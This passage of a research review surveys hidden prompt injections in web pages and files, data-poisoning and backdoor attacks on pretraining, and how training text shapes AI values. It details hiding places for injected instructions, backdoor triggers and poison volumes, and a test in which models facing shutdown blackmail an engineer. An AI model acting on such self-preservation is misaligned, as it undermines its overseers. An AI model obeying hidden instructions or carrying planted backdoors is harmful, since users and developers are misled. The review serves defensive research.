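| Raw response, with HTML and headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The results also differed by type of model:

| Models | Followed the instruction, all versions | Pointed out the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 0.6% | 20.7% |
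| Large (70 billion or more) | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed (size unknown) | 0.6% | 25.1% |

With plain text, the small models complied in 8.0% of runs and the other groups in 2.4% to 3.4%. The closed and medium models hardly ever complied with any other version. The medium models complied slightly less often than the large ones, but this difference is based on only 12 and 14 cases of compliance. It may also reflect age, because the large group includes Llama 3.1, which is older than most of the medium models.

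In six runs, the model warned the user about the hidden instruction but still followed it.

These rates come from one simple task and mostly crude instructions, so they don't show how models respond to more skilful attempts. They also don't show how often an agent would take a harmful action, because the models couldn't send messages or run commands.

### Instructions that researchers wrote

Rates were much higher in an earlier test, even though the models received HTML. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) made pairs of web pages that differed only in a hidden instruction and had two models summarise them. Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 41 of 140 pages (29.3%) and Gemma 9B on 22 (15.7%).

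| Where the instruction was | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Page description in the metadata | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden script element | 2 | 0 |

The study used eight hiding places and reports no successes for the other four, which include alt text and `display:none`. Each page had a randomly chosen hiding place, so the numbers in the table are counts, not success rates.

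The results show that models can follow an instruction even when the HTML marks it as a comment. But the study can't show whether HTML is safer than plain text, because the models always received the full HTML and the visible text together. Its pages were also short and artificial, so the instruction made up more of the input than it would on a typical real page. In the published example, the instruction asked for a summary in the style of a pirate. A model can do that and still summarise the page, but it can't return random numbers without abandoning its task.

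Invisible Unicode characters are far less effective on their own. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) added an invisible message to each of 30 trivia questions, requesting an answer other than the correct one. Graves tested three Claude models and two GPT models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2, and graded 8,308 answers. Without any hint that a message was there, the models gave the hidden answer in at most 1.1% of cases when they couldn't run code, and in between 0% and 11% when they could.

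The rate came close to 100% for some models when they could run code and the prompt explained how to decode the characters. Someone who controls only a web page can't normally add that explanation to the developer's instructions, so Graves treats the high rates as a measure of what models can decode when told how.

Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on the software that prepares the document. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) put six instructions on a fake council page about bin collections. The HTML comment and the alt text never reached the model, while the other four arrived as ordinary text. For PDFs, *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) found that a given AI service tended to let a particular kind of hidden text through nearly every time or drop it every time. A low compliance rate can therefore mean the model never received the instruction.

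Hidden text in office files can also reach a model. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a compliance report with a false security certification in hidden text. Two common extractors output this claim as a normal part of the report. Extractors for Word files can also drop text that readers see, including footnotes and insertions made with tracked changes. If a colleague used tracked changes to correct 1931 to 1932, the model might never receive the new date.

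### Is markup a cue?

Models complied most when they read pages as plain text, and Khodayari and colleagues think this is because the markup was missing. HTML shows that a passage is in a comment or hidden by styling. Once a program has removed the HTML, the passage looks like part of the article.

The note in the Ostrell Bridge article is itself an instruction. The comment marks around "Do not change to 1931" make it clear that the message is for editors. If an editor had written the note in white letters instead, the extracted text would read "It opened in 1932. Do not change to 1931. That was the ceremony." Without the comment marks, a model would have to infer who the second sentence was for.

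If models use markup this way, they must have learned to do so in training. Code corpora, which keep HTML comments, seem the most likely source, but this is a guess because none of these experiments varied the training data.

The many failed runs are the most obvious other possible explanation for the difference between formats. Khodayari and colleagues attribute them to inputs that were too long for some models, and a model that gives no answer can't obey. Leaving out the failed runs would raise the compliance rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still well below the rate for plain text. But failures could matter more than this suggests, because long inputs caused the most trouble for small models, which were also the most likely to comply.

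Compliance was just as low with snapshots as with HTML, even though snapshots rarely caused failures. This may be better evidence for the markup explanation, but a snapshot shows the page after rendering and might omit text that the browser doesn't display. The plain text was probably missing some instructions as well, since removing the HTML normally removes comments and headers. If so, models followed more than 3.9% of the instructions they actually received as plain text. The study doesn't report compliance rates that count only the instructions present in each version.

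Length could also matter. A page's HTML can be many times longer than its text, so the same instruction makes up a much smaller share of the input.

A test without any attack gives better evidence that explicit marks help. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 editing tasks. In each, a user pastes in some text and then types a casual remark below it, such as a complaint about a bad night's sleep. The model should edit the pasted text and leave out the remark. The table shows how often three of the models included it:

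| Model | Remark on the next line | Markers around the pasted text | Markers and an instruction to leave out the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0% |

Markers significantly reduced the errors in 19 of the 20 models, while an extra blank line didn't help any of them. Each comparison used the same pasted text and remark, so the markers must have made the difference. The test with web pages lacked this kind of control. But the remark wasn't an instruction, so the result shows only that markers help models tell whose text is whose. It doesn't show that markers make models less likely to obey a page.

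Panthi and colleagues also found that models rely on what a passage sounds like. When the remark resembled the pasted text, such as a code comment typed below code, Claude Opus 4.8 included it 56.0% of the time and GPT-5.6-sol 65.3%.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue that style can override role markers. They trained probes on models' internal states, using neutral web text that was identical except for its role markers. They then marked real users' messages as tool output. In four open models, the probes still gave these messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text.

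This misclassification also predicted whether the agent obeyed. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in which a web page contained the same harmful request with different text around it. The agent carried out the request in 2% of the trials where its internal state was least like the state a user's message produces, and in 70% of the trials where it was most like that state.

Role markers do have some influence. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that much of this influence comes from the special token that represents a marker, and that instruction tuning makes models prefer markers in this form. Models therefore seem to combine these markers with wording, position and other clues. HTML markup may well be one of these clues, but the evidence is only suggestive.

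A direct test would put the same instruction in the same place on the same page, once in a comment and once in an ordinary paragraph. Both versions would have to be the same length and fit within every model's input limit. Comparing models before and after post-training would help show when they learn the difference.

### Detecting and containing hidden instructions

Phrase filters use little enough compute to run on billions of pages, and since 54 templates make up 95% of the known cases, the filters would catch most of the instructions now online. But David C warns against relying on them, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A filter that checks only the text also can't distinguish a hidden instruction from a tutorial that quotes one.

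*PhantomLint*, a tool by Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, avoids the second problem by comparing the text in a file with what a reader would see. It works in four steps:

1. It searches the document's text for passages that resemble instructions to a model.
2. It makes an image of the part of the page where each suspicious passage should appear.
3. It runs text recognition on the image.
4. It reports suspicious words that are in the file but not in the image.

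The tool doesn't rely on a particular method of hiding text. It blurs low-contrast areas before running text recognition, which can otherwise read some near-white letters that people can't. Murray tested the tool on 3,402 documents and found a false-positive rate of about 0.092%. It also detected the instructions in all 26 documents that Murray made to test different hiding methods. Its first step can still miss an instruction with unusual wording, and rendering pages takes much more computing power than searching text.

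Developers can also clean and label what the model receives. Graves recommends removing only suspicious invisible characters, because some Indian scripts and emoji depend on a few of the others. David C says that marking outside text as data makes injection harder, though not impossible. Panthi and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, now does something similar by marking longer passages pasted into one of its chat boxes.

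None of these measures is reliable, so David C puts more weight on limiting what a deceived model can do. One rule is that a model reading a text should have no more permissions than the person who wrote it. An assistant reading the bridge article would then be unable to open the user's email or make a payment, whatever the page contained.

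## Can text planted on web pages poison pretraining?

Text planted on web pages can probably poison pretraining, but no published experiment has followed it from a live page into a trained model. Separate experiments show that planted reader comments could get through a typical cleaning process, and that a small amount of planted text can change a model trained on it. Some of these changes lasted through post-training, while others mostly faded. The one study that traced text from page to corpus used visible reader comments, so its survival rates don't directly apply to hidden text.

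### From the page to the parameters

An injection leaves a model's parameters $\theta$ alone, while poisoning has to change them. If $C$ is the set of clean documents, $P$ the set of planted ones and $\ell_\theta(x)$ the loss on document $x$, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{x \in C} \ell_\theta(x) + \sum_{x \in P} \ell_\theta(x)$$

The planted documents' total effect on training is tiny compared with that of the clean documents, but it can still matter where no clean documents counteract it. Suppose the planted documents all contain the same meaningless string followed by gibberish. No clean document contains the string, so the planted ones alone determine what the model learns to write after it. A false opening date for the Ostrell Bridge would be harder to teach the model, because every page with the right date trains it to predict that date instead.

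A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular piece of text, the trigger. A planted claim or preference needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

Poisoning works more slowly than prompt injection and is harder to undo. Once a model has trained on a poisoned passage, deleting the passage from the page doesn't change the model, whereas deleting an injected instruction protects the next assistant that reads the page.

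### Getting an edit into a snapshot

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could reliably get text into a dataset. Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on dumps of the site, and a dump keeps whatever version of an article was current when the software copied it. The researchers found that they could predict this moment fairly well, so someone could make an edit just before it and get the text into the dump before anyone reverted it.

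"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" used 18 months of past edits and reversions to estimate that malicious edits timed just before a Wikipedia dump could end up in the dumped copies of 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages studied was 8.2%. The study made no edits to test this, and the estimate ignores the blocks and rate limits that would probably stop an attacker from reaching those figures. It is also based on the 2022 dump schedule.

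The attack depends on builders discarding the edit history, in which the reversion follows the bad edit a few minutes later.

### How much poison does it take?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, took the next step and trained models on poisoned data. They put the poison straight into the corpus, at 0.1% of its tokens, and trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens. They then tuned the models into assistants with clean data. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after this tuning:

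- A trigger made the model answer with gibberish.
- A trigger made it repeat its prompt, which could contain private information.
- Without any trigger, the model came to favour one product over another, or a false fact over a true one.

The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after safety training. The gibberish attack was the strongest and still worked when only 0.001% of pretraining tokens were poisoned.

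Even 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens, which suggested that larger corpora would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their corpora grew. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

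*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Across 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data.

The well-known figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without post-training, and they didn't test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In another experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

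A more complicated behaviour took far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text with planted documents that linked a trigger to a harmful command, then turned them into command-line agents through clean tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers tested two triggers. With the more effective one, at a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. With the other trigger, the largest model reached 10.5%. When the researchers cut the poison for that trigger to 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4% in a single training run.

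These backdoors also left ordinary performance intact, so a builder who tested the model on normal tasks would have had no warning. Poison that merely makes a model worse is easier to notice. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text as the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ grows. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, roughly followed

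$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ change with the model's size and the length of training. They needed larger poisoned shares than the backdoor studies did, since they were looking for general damage.

### Tracing a reader comment into the corpus

All of these training experiments assume that the poison is already in the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely it is to get there. They considered someone who posts automated comments on other people's sites, much as spammers and propagandists already do. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the chances of passing each step:

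$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{extracted}) \times P(\text{not filtered out})$$

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl by Common Crawl and detected reader comments on 3.4% of them.

For the second, they worked on saved copies to avoid harming real sites. They replaced the existing comments with invented questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and extracted the text with Resiliparse. The output contained the planted text in 71.9% of cases. They also posted comments on their own test installation of WordPress, which runs most of the pages with comments, and confirmed that the comments appeared in both the HTML and the extracted text.

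For the third, they applied the filters from Dolma 3, the corpus for the open OLMo 3 models, one after another:

| Filter | Pages that passed |
|---|---|
| General rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| English only | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplied together, these give 5.5%. Deduplication removed nothing further. The whole product is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

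or 0.13%. To get $n$ poisoned pages into the corpus, someone would have to try about $n/p$ pages, where $p$ is this probability. For the 250 documents of the gibberish backdoor, that is

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. Among pages with comments, the last two factors give a survival rate of about 4%, so 250 surviving pages would take roughly 6,300 comments. Automated posting could reach either number.

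The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker in some respects. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of the pages with comments had forms that didn't require an account. If the attacker couldn't post on the others, the 190,000 would become about 820,000. HalfLife also leaves out spam filters and moderators that a scan of saved pages can't reveal. And it starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, whereas a new comment has to be online when the crawler next visits.

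A bigger problem with combining the two studies is that the planted texts differ. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens and served only to teach the backdoor, while a 37-word comment has perhaps 50 tokens and sits in a page about something else. Filters might also remove gibberish more often than the fluent comments in the HalfLife test. The figure of 190,000 is therefore a rough indication of scale.

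Fluent planted comments seem to pass the filters about as often as real comments, 7.2% of which got through. The filters score whole pages, so a short false claim under a good article benefits from the article's quality. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds to improve their chances, but the share that passed didn't rise significantly.

### What the comments did to models

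Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments would affect a model if included in its training data. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The researchers then gave each model 20 new pairs of answers, identical except for swapped names, and counted how often it gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the planted choice. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

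The table gives the increase in this score, in percentage points, over a model of the same size trained without poison, averaged over three pairs of rivals. "Tuned" means after instruction tuning on clean examples.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
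| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the poison worked. At the highest rate, the largest model chose the planted favourite 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for its clean counterpart. At the lowest rate, larger models shifted more, but they also trained on more text and therefore more poison. The 709-million-parameter model at the lowest rate and the 65-million-parameter model at the middle rate each trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens, and they shifted by 11.1 and 9.5 points. This fits the finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data.

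Tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. With only 20 test questions per pair, a remaining shift of two or three points may be mostly noise. Labels such as "User" and "Assistant" would make the poison easy to filter. Without them, the base models shifted just as much, but the largest model kept none of its shift after tuning.

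Some of the drop may come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues tested the base models in the same format as the poison, but tested the tuned models in their own chat format, where a preference tied to the poison's format would show up less clearly.

This finding conflicts with that of Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor survived tuning better in larger models. The kind of poison may explain the difference. Clean tuning examples rarely if ever contain a backdoor's trigger, so tuning on them has little chance to correct the model's response to it, but it may well change how the model compares products in general. However, Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences lasted through tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The studies also differ in their tuning data and training length, and none tested a model close to the size of the current leading ones. It is too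 early to assume that tuning protects models of that size from planted claims.

For the largest model, even the lowest poison rate means about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. At HalfLife's inclusion rate, placing that many comments would take attempts on nearly 8 million pages, far more than the 190,000 pages. Tuning then mostly erased the preference the poison had produced.

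### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements don't work for planting text in pretraining data, even though anyone can pay to put them on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves a page's HTML without running its scripts, and an advertising network fills its slot only when the scripts run. Of more than a million slots on 330,567 pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but typically with a separate document inside a frame that the surrounding page can't read. The only text that appeared in the page itself was automatic link suggestions or stray program code, never an advertiser's words.

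Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison almost completely. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages one paragraph at a time, the gibberish attack survived in 1.2% of them, the repeated prompts in 1.0%, and a trigger for unsafe answers in 6.7%. But the claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase preserves what a sentence means.

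Rewriting and tuning may therefore complement each other. Rewriting removes the strange strings that many backdoors rely on, and tuning weakened the fluent claims that rewriting leaves in place. A trigger made of ordinary words might get past both, and nobody has tested that combination.

### A rough estimate for hidden instructions

The comments in these tests were visible to every visitor, unlike HTML source comments, which Resiliparse drops, or text hidden by styling. The other studies put their poison directly into the corpus, where a sentence that was hidden on a web page is the same sequence of tokens as a visible one. No one has measured how much hidden text would get into the corpus.

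The census of hidden instructions from the previous section allows a crude guess. Khodayari and colleagues found 3,276 pages with instructions to AI systems in ordinary HTML elements. The text is already on the page, so the first HalfLife factor drops out:

$$3{,}276 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 130$$

About 130 of these pages would reach a corpus with their instructions intact, if the instructions survived as often as reader comments do. That is a big assumption, and the number could be too high for several reasons:

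- Resiliparse may detect and remove some of the hidden elements.
- Some of the pages came from scans of internet servers and may never be in a public crawl.
- Many are near-copies from a few sites, so deduplication could remove most of them.
- Some instructions sit on job listings and similar pages, which may do worse than average in a quality filter.

It could also be too low:

- The researchers searched only about half of one crawl, and only for known phrases.
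- Builders combine many crawls, and most of these instructions stay online for months.
- A paragraph in the body of a page may survive extraction more often than a comment below it.
- Some builders may combine several extractors, which Li and colleagues warn could let in more harmful content.
- The count leaves out structured data and source comments, which can reach training through other routes, such as code corpora.

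Even 130 surviving pages would be unlikely to act as a backdoor. They contain many different instructions, while the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment all paired the same trigger with the same response. The pages also usually lack a response. A page with a hidden request for random numbers normally doesn't include the numbers, so a model trained on it learns to predict the request but gets no example of anyone following it.

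### Defences in data curation

Rendering each page as a browser does before extracting its text would be the most direct defence against text hidden by styling. In the census, only 281 of the 2,703 instructions hidden by styling used the settings that switch off an element's display or visibility, so a rule that checked only those settings would miss most of them. Low contrast helped hide 2,397 of the 2,703, and something else on the page covered 1,860. Many were hidden in several ways at once. Murray, whose tool compares a file's text with its rendered image, also describes hiding words by placing a picture over them.

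Rendering every page to find hidden text would be slow. Khodayari and colleagues gave each page 30 seconds to load. At that pace, the 2.14 billion pages of the August 2026 crawl would take about 2,000 years of browser time. A dataset builder could greatly reduce that time by waiting less and rendering only the small share of pages that pass the quality filter. Removing hidden text would also remove some honest text, such as sections that open when a reader clicks on them, and it would leave false claims in visible comments.

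Filters that look for odd text can also miss planted text. Zhang and colleagues expected that planted claims in plain English would pass most of them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one such filter on poisoned fine-tuning examples. The filter removes text that is hard for a language model to predict. At a setting that wrongly flags up to 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in a set of exam questions, because the poison was more predictable than the clean text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), models learned a secret sequence from planted text that made up less than 0.005% of the data. The sequence appeared nowhere in the corpus, so searching for it would have found nothing. The method was meant to help dataset owners detect whether someone had trained on their data.

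Better filters are possible. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports catching 98.4% of poisoned examples in collections of captioned images, while discarding 5.4% of the clean ones. If a filter for web text did as well, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents to survive it would have to get about 16,000 into the data being filtered. That is a serious obstacle, but developers may not want to lose one clean page in twenty. A text filter may also have less to compare, since there are no images to check against the words.

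Checking provenance, meaning where a passage came from and who could have written it, is a more promising defense against text planted in reader comments. Graf and colleagues suggest that extractors separate comments from the main text, so that builders can drop them or filter them more strictly. Builders could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare a page with its copy from an earlier crawl to find newly added comments. Dropping all comments would be simplest, but it would remove much of the disagreement recorded on the web.

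For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. Someone building a dataset from the full revision history could get much of this benefit without Wikimedia's help by choosing the latest version of each article that had stood for at least a day.

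The open web has no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors. Carlini and colleagues consider trusting only content that appears on many independent sites, which would force an attacker to plant it more widely. That would work best for well-known facts. If only the county's road register listed the correct date, 1932, and a dozen travel sites had copied 1931 from the plaque, the rule would keep the wrong date.

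## Can hidden text shape a model's values?

There is probably too little hidden text today to shape a model's values. Developers have changed how models handle moral choices by training them on large sets of documents about AI, but those documents were ordinary text. Nobody seems to have tested whether text hidden on web pages could have the same effect.

Value shaping means changing a model's general dispositions, so that it behaves differently in many situations, including ones the training text never mentions. It differs from a backdoor, which needs a trigger, and from a planted claim or preference, which concerns one subject. For example, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different documents. The first copy's documents attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking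 for affordable things. The second copy's documents attributed them to a liking for American things. Both copies then learned from the same examples of these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

For hidden text to do this, four things would have to be true:

1. Text about how AI systems behave changes the behaviour of models trained on it.
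2. The change outlasts post-training.
3. Hidden text can carry descriptions of this kind.
4. Enough of it survives cleaning.

### Training on accounts of AI behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training models on text about deceptive or power-seeking AI makes them more likely to act that way. The researchers call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, and by "misaligned" they mean acting against what developers and users intend. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, varying the text about AI.

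The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each describes an AI in a difficult situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad option.

The researchers took 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts. For each of these questions, they had language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the good action and about as many in which it takes the bad one. The documents look like research papers, news reports, textbook chapters or film summaries, and explain why the AI rejected the alternative. One model's training text included about 5.5 billion tokens of the aligned documents, roughly 1% of the total, and another's included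 as many tokens of the misaligned ones. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

Some models received only 500 million tokens of these documents, either during mid-training or in a short extra stage at the end. The last column of the table shows scores after post-training on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, with a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

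| Text about AI in training | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the web contains | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Most of it removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Aligned documents in mid-training only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| Aligned documents at the very end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
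| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned documents in mid-training only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned documents at the very end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |

The aligned documents cut the score from 45% to 9%. They worked about as well on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers. Adding them worked much better than removing the web's own discussion of AI.

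It is less clear that the model's values changed. Picking one of two options in a quiz is very different from acting, and the documents cover the same kinds of dilemma as the questions. When the researchers instead used fiction about admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, the score improved much less. The aligned documents also barely changed the model's results on a test of broad personality traits. The model may mainly have learned what a good AI does in the dilemmas that safety researchers write about.

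The researchers trained each model only once, and the baseline was weak. OLMo-2, an open model of similar size that was not trained on these documents, scored 7.7% on the article questions with the same prompt, so standard training can evidently produce scores this low.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, offer better evidence of a general change. Their method is also the closest to hidden text, because they inserted short passages into unrelated documents. They used a language model to generate each passage, a first-person reflection on part of a web page based on a written list of principles. The reflections appeared at random points in about 10% of the documents, each after a special token. They averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

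The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Those trained with reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted, while those trained without reflections favoured learning and creativity. The models trained with reflections also chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often. The difference was only about 2 points in a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text.

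Adding the same reflections only at the end of pretraining made models better at refusing harmful requests but didn't change their ranking of values. Tice and colleagues found that late documents had the largest effect before post-training. The two studies used different texts and tests, so they don't show when such text matters most.

### Does the change outlast post-training?

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, most of the benefit of the aligned documents remained after post-training and after further training on about 1.9 million quiz and programming conversations. Surprisingly, the model that received misaligned documents throughout training ended up with a lower misalignment score than the baseline (20.9% against 33.5%). Perhaps bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned a lot about it. Misaligned documents added late in training, however, still left the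 score about 9 points above the baseline.

This post-training involved no reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of how leading companies train their models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test that included reinforcement learning. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but not in safety.

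On the original quiz, the three copies scored in the expected order, though with smaller differences. On more realistic conversations, the aligned and misaligned copies usually behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents. On one benchmark, the misaligned copy behaved best. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI safety at all may have mattered more than whether the AI in the story behaved well. The experiment used one set of documents, about 340 million tokens, and the researchers warn that other texts, or inserting them earlier, might work better.

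Anthropic's results are more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its model should behave, and on stories about AIs acting well. In one test, the model is at a fictional company that plans to shut it down, and it has material it could use to blackmail an engineer. Training on the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

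Several differences could explain why the two companies got different results. OpenAI's documents describe what various fictional AIs did, while Anthropic's explain the principles and character of one named assistant. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only right answers. The second difference fits a wider pattern, in which documents work best when later training supports them:

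- Li, Wichers and colleagues reduced harmful actions by an agent from 68% to 5% in one model by combining documents with example conversations. Neither came close alone.
- Minder and colleagues found that the improvement in moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers were written in the same style as the reflections.
- Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used about 3,000 documents to teach an 8-billion-parameter model compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated training examples.

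Brazilek and Tidmarsh's comparison also favours the documents, which supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. But the fading matters more for hidden text, because someone who plants text on a web page has no control over post-training and can only hope that it reinforces the text, while Anthropic can follow its documents with training that reinforces them.

Hidden text may leave traces in a model that remain after post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's internal state that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining, and that researchers can still use them to steer the model after post-training. This shows that the representations last, but it doesn't show that the influence of any particular document lasts.

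Training on good documents also doesn't make a model's values robust. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misaligned in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their aligned documents gave no protection against it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that synthetic documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Kyle O'Brien, one of Tice's co-authors, describes follow-up work on this problem as modestly positive but not ready for production. O'Brien thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but is unsure whether it is the most important risk.

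### What hidden text contains

Someone could hide a description of a well-behaved or badly behaved AI in a page, but most of the hidden text that researchers have found doesn't describe an AI's behavior. The instructions in the census by Khodayari and colleagues are mainly bare demands, while the documents in the experiments above describe what an AI did and why, which gives a model something to imitate.

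Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations in which an assistant refuses to do something unethical, but this reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A hidden one-line command is too short to include such a discussion.

Web text that wasn't written to shape a model's values may also have only a weak effect on them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on human-written web documents didn't make models coherently misaligned, no matter how the researchers selected the documents. Fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did, with misaligned answers in up to 10.4% of cases. These results come from fine-tuning, so they don't rule out a slower effect in pretraining.

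### How much would it take?

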